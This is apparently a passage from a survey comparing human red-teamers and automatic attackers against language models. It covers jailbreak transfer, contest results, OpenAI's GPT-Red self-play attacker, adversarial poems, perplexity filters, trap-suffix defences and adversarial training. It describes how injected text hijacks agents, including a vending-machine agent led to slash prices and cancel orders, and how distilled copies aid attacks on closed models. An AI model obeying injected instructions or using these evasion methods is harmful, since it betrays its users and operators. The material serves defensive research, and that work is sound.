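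Transfer depends on both the source and the target model, and prompts that beat a stronger model seem more likely to work against a weaker one. Selection probably explains some of this. A weak prompt might succeed against an easy model and count as one of the successful attacks on it, but it would fail on o3 and never enter the comparison. Attacks on o3 may therefore transfer better because the weak prompts have been excluded, even if attacking o3 didn't lead anyone to write better prompts.

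According to the study, the transfer suggests shared vulnerabilities, which could cause different companies' systems to fail in the same way. If a business switched to another company's agent after an attack, the same prompt might still work.

### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea of shared vulnerabilities on 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 existing jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and had every model write ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. For each prompt and model, they calculated

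strength = average score of the ten replies

success = highest score among the ten replies

They used a prompt's strength on the source model to predict whether it would succeed on the target model. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of the ten replies scored 0.5 or higher. This standard is easier to meet than one requiring a harmful reply every time, but it is the same for all the models.

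They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others whose internal representations were closest to it in each model, and compared the two lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If the two lists of 100 neighbours share 60, they contain 140 distinct instructions in total, and the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Harmless instructions should not trigger a refusal, so models can't score as similar just because they refuse the same things.

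The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer, at least among these models, but not necessary.

The pattern was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues suggest that it becomes stronger as models grow. But only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Models from one family tend to have similar training data and safety training, either of which could make them vulnerable to the same prompts. A correlation alone can't distinguish these causes from the effect of similar representations.

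The researchers therefore tried to make models more similar by training one model (the student) to imitate the answers of a model from another family (the teacher) to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them, but never the teacher's answers to such requests. In one of the three pairs, Qwen2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59.

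After this training, prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes optimised on the student. This experiment used open models to run much the same test that Zou and colleagues had proposed for explaining Vicuna's link to GPT-3.5.

The experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but training changes more than the student's similarity to the teacher. It may also change which prompts count as strong on the student. If the added refusals made the student resist weak jailbreaks, the jailbreaks that still worked would tend to be stronger and would transfer better to any model. Training the same student on a third model's answers and then attacking the original teacher would show whether imitating the teacher was responsible. Similarity also increased sharply early in training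 and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues think this may be because they measured similarity at only one layer.

Some researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and that safety training's failure to generalise is only part of the problem. Their results don't require this conclusion. If two models represent inputs in similar ways, their safety training may well fail to generalise to the same inputs. A prompt would then work on each model because safety training didn't generalise to it, and shared representations could explain why both models are vulnerable to the same prompt.

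The experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests a practical way to attack a closed model. An attacker could collect its answers to harmless questions, which would not look suspicious, train an open model to imitate them, and run a gradient search on the copy. The experiment imitated only open models with up to 27 billion parameters. A leading commercial model is likely to be much harder to imitate, and may have separate filters that the copy would not reproduce.

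### Do readable prompts transfer better?

There are reasons to expect hand-written prompts to transfer between models better than meaningless suffixes found by automatic search. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing, so a persuasive story should have a similar meaning to all of them. A meaningless suffix lacks this advantage, and another model's tokeniser may split it into different tokens from those the search chose.

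Unreadable prompts can transfer between models. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models with quite different tokenisers, and the garbled passages that Duan and colleagues optimised on two small models were partly intelligible to GPT-4o. Readable prompts can also fail to transfer. The human-written templates that Yu and colleagues found most effective on ChatGPT and Vicuna mostly failed on Llama 2 7B Chat, which also resisted the suffixes that Meade and colleagues transferred to it. Failed transfer may therefore reflect the target model's general resistance to attack rather than the kind of prompt used.

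Published success rates for hand-written and optimised prompts are not directly comparable, because the prompts were selected in different ways. Wei and colleagues' best combination of techniques succeeded for 94% of 32 requests on an early GPT-4, but they identified it by testing 30 methods on GPT-4 itself. The better of Zou and colleagues' two Vicuna suffixes succeeded for 34.5% of 388 requests. They made their suffixes without using GPT-4 and then tested only a few on it, so their figure is much closer to a measure of pure transfer.

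Zou and colleagues' own comparison has the opposite problem, because it tested their suffixes against one of the simplest hand-written jailbreaks, which nobody had tried to improve. The suffixes did far better than this prompt, which asks the model to begin its reply agreeably.

The best comparison of transfer to new requests is between GCG and AutoDAN, whose suffixes are readable. AutoDAN's suffixes transferred much better than GCG's when each method optimised on only one request, but GCG's transferred better with more requests, unless there was a filter. Readability may limit overfitting by ruling out many odd token sequences that suit only one request, but AutoDAN's suffixes could also be longer, which may explain some of the difference.

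Zou and colleagues noticed that suffixes optimised on several requests and models were more likely to contain recognisable phrases. One included an instruction to put "Sure" in the reply, which is close to the search's objective. The observation is anecdotal, but it suggests that a suffix that has to work in many settings may come to rely on the ordinary meaning of words.

None of these results shows that readable prompts transfer better between models. A fair test would give both methods the same number of tries on the same source model and choose the prompts using only that model. It would use the same requests and judge for every target, and report the prompts' average success rate as well as the best one. Without those controls, a method can seem to transfer well because it had more tries, or because somebody picked its best prompt after seeing the target's replies.

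## People and automatic attackers tested on the same targets

Direct comparisons between people and automatic attackers contradict each other. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that people did better than automatic methods against every defence tested. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automatic attacker of that name succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios, and people in 13%. GPT-Red is newer and much stronger than the methods tested in 2024, but the studies also differ in how many tries and what feedback each side got, and in what the researchers counted as one result.

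Many of the people in these studies are red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A group of 100 people who each try every scenario once could therefore break almost all of them, although each person would break only one in 20. An algorithm that makes 100 attempts at each scenario benefits in the same way.

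The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the scenarios are unbreakable and each attempt on the others has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but 20 attempts on each scenario would break only 44% of them, and 100 attempts would break 50%.

Real contests look more like the second case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. On Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded. If participants had spread these attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, the formula would predict at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13, or 35%. A success rate per attempt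 therefore can't be converted into a pooled rate without results for each scenario.

### Attacks that people judge invalid

Earlier research on text classifiers raised the separate problem of whether an automatic attack had really fooled the model. If an algorithm changes "a good film" to "a bad film" and the classifier's answer changes to "negative", the classifier has made no mistake.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people check whether altered texts still matched their original labels. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Automatic methods swapped in synonyms, introduced typos or rephrased sentences. A filter kept only altered texts that fooled all three of the models used for development and stayed close to the original. Methods that changed individual words, for example,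 could change no more than 15% of them. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it if at least four chose the original label.

On film reviews, the average success rate of the automatic methods fell from 63.5% to 6.5% after these checks. Wang and colleagues say around 90% of the automatic examples either changed the meaning or misled people too. However, their breakdown shows the filter removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them, because they failed on other models or changed too many words. Roughly 50–70% of the texts people read failed, which is still a high enough share to mean that many published success rates from this period were too high.

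The benchmark also included four hand-written sets, and models usually did worse on these than on the automatic changes. DeBERTa, which had the best overall score, answered 47–75% correctly on each type of automatic change and 23–54% on the hand-written sets. There were exceptions, such as T5, which did better on one hand-written set than on any type of automatic change. The results are good evidence that automatic attacks need checking, but they don't show that people are better attackers, because the hand-written sets tested different skills, such as handling negation and numbers, and one contained sentences people had written specifically to fool a model.

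### One message against a whole conversation

People have another advantage against chat models because they can spread an attack over several messages. Li and colleagues gave 240 harmful requests to red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. They used an ordinary chat window, without access to weights or probabilities, and each had up to 30 minutes per request. A second person started from scratch if the first succeeded only partly, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected the result.

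The researchers compared them with six automatic methods, including GCG, PAIR, GPTFUZZER and the genetic AutoDAN, all at their default settings. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with four different defences. One of these, RR, is the circuit-breaker defence that Geisler and colleagues also attacked.

| Defence | People | Best single automatic method | At least one of the automatic methods |
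|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The paper summarises its results as human success rates above 70% against defences that held automatic attacks to single-digit rates. This fits LAT and Cygnet well, but people reached only 52% on RR, and on DERTA the combined rate for the automatic methods was not far below the human rate. The automatic results for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, which tested fewer methods, so the human and automatic rates in that row are not directly comparable.

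Every automatic method sent a single message, while 91.6% of the human attackers' successes took more than one. If only one-message successes counted, the humans' average success rate across the four defences would fall from 71% to about 6%. That would be unfair, because they had no reason to finish in one message and might have managed it if asked. But we can't tell from the study how much of their advantage came from skill and how much from the extra turns. A multi-turn automatic attack would have helped to separate the two, but Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the obvious candidate, because its code was not available.

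They warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, partly because human testing costs orders of magnitude more. Their clearest finding is that automatic tests can rank defences wrongly. Cygnet looked safer than RR under automatic attack, but people broke Cygnet more often.

### When attackers choose their own method

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a public website run by their security company, Dreadnode. Its users try to make language models reveal hidden information or break other rules, either by typing messages or by having a program send them. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

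The success rate was 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without, counting all of a user's work on one challenge as one case, however long it took. Individual attempts succeeded only 1.97% of the time.

Users who automated their attacks made an average of 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for those who worked by hand. (Mulla and colleagues describe these as averages per session, but they add up to the total number of attempts only if they are averages per user and challenge.) On these figures, users working by hand solved about one challenge for every 17 attempts, and users with automation about one for every 680. Automation therefore had a higher success rate per challenge, but its success rate per attempt was about 40 times lower. Success per challenge matters more to an attacker who can send unlimited messages, because a program can make many attempts with little effort, while success per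 attempt matters more if the target limits or monitors messages.

The way the researchers identified automation adds to the problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who lost interest after three tries counted as a manual failure. They then used a trained classifier and language models to judge less obvious cases.

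Users also chose whether to automate. People who can write a suitable program may be better attackers anyway, which would raise the success rate of automation. But few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in five minutes, so automated attempts were more common on hard challenges. Comparing results within each challenge removes this second bias. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but the numbers were often tiny, and at least two of the 25 had only one automated success.

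More than half of the automated cases were hybrids, in which the user also worked by hand on the same challenge. Users solved 63.1% of the hybrid cases and 76.9% of the purely automated ones. A case counted as automated if a program sent the messages, even if they came from a fixed list and no algorithm revised them to improve a score. The study is better evidence about the value of persistence than about whether people or programs write better prompts.

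### A contest and a search algorithm

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an optimisation algorithm on the 29 scenarios that appeared in both their contest and their automatic tests. In each, the attacker used a prompt injection to try to make an agent carry out a different task. The algorithm was a genetic search in which a language model rewrote the most promising prompts. It ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries.

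Together, the participants had a 100% success rate, compared with 69% for the algorithm. Individual participants' results were much closer to the algorithm's. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the algorithm, and the other two did worse than the algorithm.

Even this comparison is rough. Participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, and Nasr and colleagues say that requiring the same number of attempts on each would have given a more reliable result. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which gave participants a reason to spend time shortening prompts that already worked. The algorithm's success varied widely from run to run, so several independent runs might improve its result a good deal.

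Most individual submissions failed. On models without an added defence, the success rate per submission ranged from 0% to 29%, depending on the model and the task.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The attacking models in PAIR and similar methods have fixed weights and have never practised the task. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, describe an attacking model that learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which attacker and defenders train against each other. Each round works roughly as follows:

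1. The program picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent send out private data.
2. The attacker sees some of the context, such as the user's last message, and drafts a prompt. It can test the draft on the defender, look at what the defender did and revise. It often sees the probabilities of the defender's tokens too.
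3. The attacker submits a final prompt, and the program discards the earlier tests. A prompt that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not control, earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the submitted prompt in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
5. Training adjusts both models to make the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

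When the defenders learned to resist one kind of prompt, the attacker's success rate dropped until the attacker found another kind. Early in training it wrote plain commands to ignore previous instructions, and later it wrote text that imitated the defender's reasoning. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of prompts, so the researchers used many defenders. In one experiment with nine defenders, prompts developed against one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker was adapting to each target.

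GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent GPT-5 models. It therefore starts on a new target with a lot of external knowledge, from both GPT-5.5's training and its own.

### GPT-Red compared with contest participants

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, and it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios.

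The 13% for people is harder to interpret, but it is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks on GPT-5.1. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate, and say that they replaced the human-written attacks in the contest's dataset with new ones. OpenAI describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, but it is unlikely to be the share that at least one person broke, because in the original contest that share was 35% or more for every model. It is also higher than the success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% for any model. If the 13% is an average over individual attacks, it measures how well a typical saved attack works and is weak evidence of what the participants could achieve together.

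The number of tests could explain a large part of the gap. Thirteen independent attempts with a 13% chance each would produce at least one success 84% of the time. This is only an illustration, since contest participants could also test a prompt before submitting it, and GPT-Red's tests were not independent. But the GPT-Red study also includes direct evidence that testing matters. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. Training also helped, since GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tests.

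The two sides also faced different tasks. Contest participants spread their efforts over 13 models from several companies, whose names the organisers hid. The organisers included GPT-5.1 only in the second of the two main rounds. GPT-Red could focus on GPT-5.1 after training against other OpenAI models. If similar models share weaknesses, as Angell and colleagues found, that training would have been particularly useful against GPT-5.1.

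According to the paper, people may still do better than GPT-Red in some cases, because they may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it has not explored. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several turns, the conditions under which Li and colleagues' red-teamers did well. In one case, people and GPT-Red arrived at the same idea, which was to write text that imitates the target model's own reasoning. This was the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the contest, although it worked in only 4.3% of attempts.

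OpenAI's result is strong evidence that a trained attacker can find far more working prompts than a typical contest entry provides, but much weaker evidence that GPT-Red would beat a skilled person with the same access to GPT-5.1 and the same number of tests. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

### Poems by people and by a model

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each poem to 25 models from nine companies, only once per model. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe, according to a majority of three judging models. They then used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. About 43% of these succeeded, a higher rate than for the same requests in prose.

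The two sets contained different requests, so the gap of 19 percentage points doesn't show that people write more effective poems. The hand-written poems dealt with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI, while the benchmark covered 12 categories, including defamation, privacy and specialised advice. The researchers also selected their 20 poems, whereas DeepSeek-R1 converted each request in one pass, with instructions not to strengthen it. A fair comparison would require people and DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite the same requests.

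The converted poems were not automatically optimised either, since nothing scored or revised them. They do show that a model can copy a human technique from a few examples. DeepSeek-R1 received five of the hand-written poems as examples of style and applied the technique to 60 times as many requests as the full hand-written set covered.

In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the human side consisted only of old prompts, which can put it at a disadvantage. AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak from the web, had an average success rate of 62% across nine models, but GCG could run on only five of them. On those five, AIM averaged 41%, compared with 57% for GCG and 70% for the genetic AutoDAN. AIM never worked on Llama 3, although 39% of the same questions succeeded without any jailbreak. The model's developer had probably trained it to refuse this well-known prompt.

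The AIM prompt also stayed the same for every question, while the automatic methods could revise theirs many times. A person who could read Llama 3's refusals would soon have tried something else.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Target | Access | Budget | Unit counted | Skill of the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Text classifiers | Weights for some automatic methods; prompts then transferred | Varied by method | Altered texts | Crowd workers and experts |
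| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B with four defences | People: chat only. Two automatic methods: weights | People: 30 minutes each, up to three people. Automatic: default settings, one message | Harmful requests | Experienced professionals |
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 security challenges | Black-box | No common limit; about 8 attempts by hand, 472 with automation | One user on one challenge | Anyone who signed up |
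| Nasr and colleagues | Agents in 29 scenarios | Black-box | People: no common limit. Search: one run of up to 800 queries | Scenarios, pooled over people | Open contest, beginners to experts |
| OpenAI | Agents using GPT-5.1 | Black-box; GPT-Red often saw token probabilities in training | People: a three-week contest. GPT-Red: repeated tests after a very large training run | Scenarios, probably averaged over human attacks | Open contest, beginners to experts |
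| Bisconti and colleagues | 25 chat models | Black-box | One try per poem | Replies | The researchers |
| Chu and colleagues | Nine chat models | Black-box for human prompts; weights for some automatic methods | Human prompts: fixed. Automatic: up to 50 revisions, or 500 steps for GCG | Forbidden questions | Unknown writers of popular prompts |

Differences in the unit of counting are the easiest to correct, because researchers could report every result both per attempt and per scenario. Differences in feedback are harder to remove. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions given to human red-teamers with those given to automatic agents. It found that people usually judge success after an attack is over, while agents receive scores during the attack and use them to guide the next attempt. People can use scores too, as the quiz writers did when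 a display showed them which words had given the answer away. An experiment could give both sides the same feedback, but most studies let each side use its usual tools.

The automatic attackers have also changed. Li and colleagues tested general methods from 2023 and earlier at their default settings, whereas GPT-Red was built on one of the leading models of 2026 and then trained through practice. This probably made a difference. GPT-5.5 matched the average human attack without any testing, which suggests that language models have become much better at writing such prompts. But no study has compared the old and new attackers with the same people on the same targets, so we don't know how large the improvement is.

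The human attackers differ at least as much. Nasr and colleagues point out that contests attract many beginners, whose failures lower the average. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that the best attacker on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Fredrikson says attacks on AI agents now take far more technical expertise, and fewer people are both able and willing to carry them out.

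A human success rate therefore depends on when the contest took place and who entered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. The report also describes tests of one model, Beam, with both the contest's scenarios and Shade, Gray Swan's automatic attacker. OpenAI's 13% figure comes from the first round, so GPT-Red was compared with attacks people had written months earlier.

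## What each kind of prompt contributes to defences

A defence that stops one kind of adversarial prompt may do nothing against another, so a developer who tests a gibberish filter only with GCG suffixes will overestimate how safe the system is. Developers also use successful attacks as training data, where variety may matter as much as quantity.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

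perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ]

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is about 5.6. If every token has a probability of 0.0001, as might happen in a meaningless suffix, the perplexity is 10,000.

A long ordinary passage can hide such a suffix. If 80 tokens at the first level come before 20 at the second, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 25, lower than that of many ordinary prompts. Many filters therefore check short stretches of text, called windows. A 10-token window entirely inside the suffix would still score 10,000.

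Researchers proposed these filters within weeks of GCG's publication in 2023. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one filter on whole prompts and another on 10-token windows. They set each threshold just high enough to let through a standard set of harmful requests that had no suffixes. On five models, the filters caught essentially every GCG prompt.

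On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary requests, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting that many legitimate requests untenable and suggested sending suspicious prompts for further checks instead.

Jain and colleagues then added a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss. With a moderate penalty, almost all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the suffixes were hardly more effective than no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. They concluded that the search algorithms of the time were too weak to find suffixes that were both low in perplexity and effective, and left open whether stronger algorithms could. Within months, Zhu and colleagues'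 AutoDAN, which writes readable suffixes from left to right, achieved both.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with GCG suffixes, 79 hand-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the GCG prompts, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

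A GCG prompt is seldom very short, because it consists of a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, which greatly reduced false alarms. On the test prompts, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to ordinary text.

Later tests show that automatically optimised prompts can get past these filters too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against Beam Search, an attack that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable prompts. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on Qwen2.5-7B. In a test on 100 harmful requests, a filter cut GCG's success rate from 28% to 4% but had no effect on two other automatic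 attacks, the genetic AutoDAN (61%) and JSAA (94%).

A perplexity filter separates readable prompts from unreadable ones, whether a person or an algorithm wrote them. So it might also catch some hand-written prompts, such as a request encoded in Base64.

Paraphrasing is another defence whose effect depends on the form of the prompt. Jain and colleagues used a second model to reword each prompt before it reached the target model, hoping to keep the meaning but break up the exact sequence of tokens. This should weaken a GCG suffix more than a role-play prompt, whose story can survive rewording.

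### Comparing attacks at equal fluency

Success rates measured without a filter don't show whether an attack that produces gibberish or one that produces prose would work better against a system with a filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) makes the comparison fairer by requiring all attacks to pass the same filter, and it records how much computation each attack uses.

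The filter doesn't use a neural network, because perplexities from different language models are not comparable and it is hard to say why a model finds a text improbable. Instead, it uses counts of bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens, from a collection of a trillion tokens. In its simplest form, the estimate is

p(second token | first token) = count of the pair / count of the first token

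If "weather" occurs 1,000 times and "forecast" follows it 200 times, the estimated probability of "forecast" after "weather" is 0.2. The filter calculates perplexity over a rolling window of eight tokens, and its threshold lets through 99.9% of normal text. When it rejects a prompt, a person can look up which pairs of tokens were responsible.

The researchers adapted five attacks to this filter. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each adapted attack succeeded, averaged over the target models.

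| Attack | How it produces a prompt | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a suffix, added to a hand-written template | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient search | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | Changes to a pool of prompts based on human-written jailbreaks | 19% |
| PAIR | Revision by an attacking model | 13% |
| BEAST | Search guided by a model's token probabilities | 10% |

GCG did better than PAIR here, although PAIR writes ordinary sentences. In 2023, by contrast, filters stopped nearly all GCG prompts. One reason for the difference is that the researchers let GCG adapt to the filter. The filter is also much more permissive. It rejects about 0.1% of normal texts, whereas the filters that Jain and colleagues tested rejected 6–9% of ordinary requests. A developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms has to accept a filter that more adversarial prompts can pass.

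PRS, the most successful method in the ranking, combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by automatic search. The ranking doesn't show how much each part contributes, so it doesn't show which kind of prompt is stronger. It does suggest that developers should test the two together.

The attacks are also equally fluent only by the measure of a bigram model, which scores each token using only the one before it. A string of common token pairs can therefore pass even if the whole makes no sense. The study found that successful attacks tend to use rare pairs, including some typical of program code or Reddit posts. Those pairs also occur in legitimate prompts, so blocking them all would cause more false alarms.

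### Making gradient search fail

A perplexity filter examines a finished prompt, while Du and colleagues' defence, which they have since renamed Snare, interferes with the search that produces it. Snare trains the model so that attacks like GCG, which search by reducing the loss on an agreeable opening to the model's reply, move towards suffixes that don't work.

The developer first chooses 100 rare trap suffixes. Training then uses pairs of prompts that contain the same harmful request, one with a random suffix and the other with some of the suffix's tokens replaced by trap tokens. One part of the training adds the penalty

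penalty = max(0, attack loss with trap − attack loss without trap + 0.42)

Suppose the attack loss is 3.0 without the trap and 2.9 with it. The penalty is then 0.32, and it reaches zero only when the loss with the trap is 2.58 or lower. An attacker who tries a trap token will therefore see the loss fall and probably keep the token.

A second part of the training stops the loss from falling so far that the model complies. A third changes the model's gradients so that trap tokens rank among the most promising swaps. The fourth trains the model to answer a prompt containing a trap with something harmless that doesn't sound like a refusal, because some attacks stop as soon as the response contains no refusal phrase. Du and colleagues also train the model on everyday instructions to keep it useful.

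If an attack succeeds anyway, its suffix may contain trap tokens, which act as a fingerprint. The defender can look for them by calculating

traceability = trap tokens in the prompt / all tokens in the prompt

In the experiments, a single trap token was enough to count an attack as traced.

Du and colleagues tested five automatic attacks on three models, with 100 harmful requests for each combination. They report that Snare reduced the average success rate from 53% to 1%. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", but the detailed results list 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%.) They counted a jailbreak as a success only if it left no fingerprint. With Snare, 124 of the 1,500 attacks (about 8%) produced a harmful answer, and 109 of those were traceable. This is still a large improvement, but tracing a jailbreak doesn't undo the harm from an answer the user has already received.

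The fingerprints may also cause false alarms. Du and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 80th percentile for ordinary prompts, so up to a fifth of those prompts could exceed it. A defender who treated every prompt above the threshold as an attack would wrongly accuse many users.

When the attacker knew and avoided every one of Snare's trap tokens, GCG succeeded on none of 25 requests on Qwen2.5-7B, even with up to 4,000 rounds. But without a defence, GCG succeeded on only 28% of requests on that model, so about seven successes in 25 would have been normal. The tests also used GCG's usual objective. Geisler and colleagues broke the circuit-breaker defence by changing the objective, and the same approach might work on Snare, whose traps are built around the loss on a fixed opening.

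Snare is poorly suited to defending against hand-written prompts. A person who invents a role-play scenario doesn't follow the model's loss or gradients, so the traps can't mislead them. They are also unlikely to use the rare trap tokens that would leave a fingerprint in the prompt. Du and colleagues exclude purely semantic attacks, and attacks that don't search repeatedly, from the scope of their work, and they report no tests on hand-written prompts.

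The genetic AutoDAN attack stops when the reply contains no refusal phrase. In tests with Snare in place, between 96% and 100% of its apparent successes, depending on the model, were harmless replies. A person writing prompts by hand would have read the reply, seen that it was useless and tried again.

Snare uses much less memory and adds much less delay than its main competitors. It needs about 16 MB of extra memory and adds almost no delay. In the same tests, GuardReasoner, a separate model that examines prompts before they reach the main one, reduced the average attack success rate to nearly zero, but it needed about 16 GB and added ten seconds. A model that judges what a prompt asks for could in principle also catch hand-written attacks, but these tests don't measure that advantage because they use automatic attacks.

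### Attacks as training data

In adversarial training, the developer collects attacks that work, shows them to the model, and rewards it for resisting them while still doing its normal job. This doesn't depend on recognising text that looks suspicious. But the model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack it has seen. Jain and colleagues note that adversarial training in earlier research protected models against only a narrow class of attacks.

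A useful training set therefore has to be large and varied. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes people as good at finding a variety of problems, and automatic methods as good at producing examples in bulk. The automatic methods of the time tended either to repeat known strategies or to find new ones that didn't work. OpenAI responded by adding a diversity reward, which its attacking model earned for attacks that differed from earlier ones.

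By 2026, OpenAI no longer considered human-written attacks numerous or varied enough for training, though it described them as valuable in its announcement of GPT-Red. This attacking model, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, was meant to solve the problem, and it did better than contest participants in OpenAI's comparison.

OpenAI has used increasingly strong early versions of GPT-Red to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3. One of these versions found a class of attack that imitates the target's reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the finished GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier.

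A model can also resist attacks by refusing more requests or doing less. OpenAI tested for both and reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected, so its improved resistance to attacks seems real.

But the 0.05% measures robustness to a known attacker. The test scenarios were absent from training, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, whose prompts GPT-5.6 had trained on. GPT-Red had also finished its own training by then, so it could not train against the new model. An attacker that used different methods, or one that had trained against GPT-5.6, might do much better. This is a serious possibility because Nasr and colleagues showed that defences that look nearly perfect on standard tests can fail when attackers adapt to them.

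The figure is also an average over attempts, so it doesn't show how many scenarios GPT-Red could break if it kept trying.

GPT-Red can also help developers find weaknesses in live systems. OpenAI tried it on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then used its attack on the real agent, getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested. An automatic attacker can repeat the test every time the agent changes, although a person could have found the same weaknesses.

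### When a larger collection gives less protection

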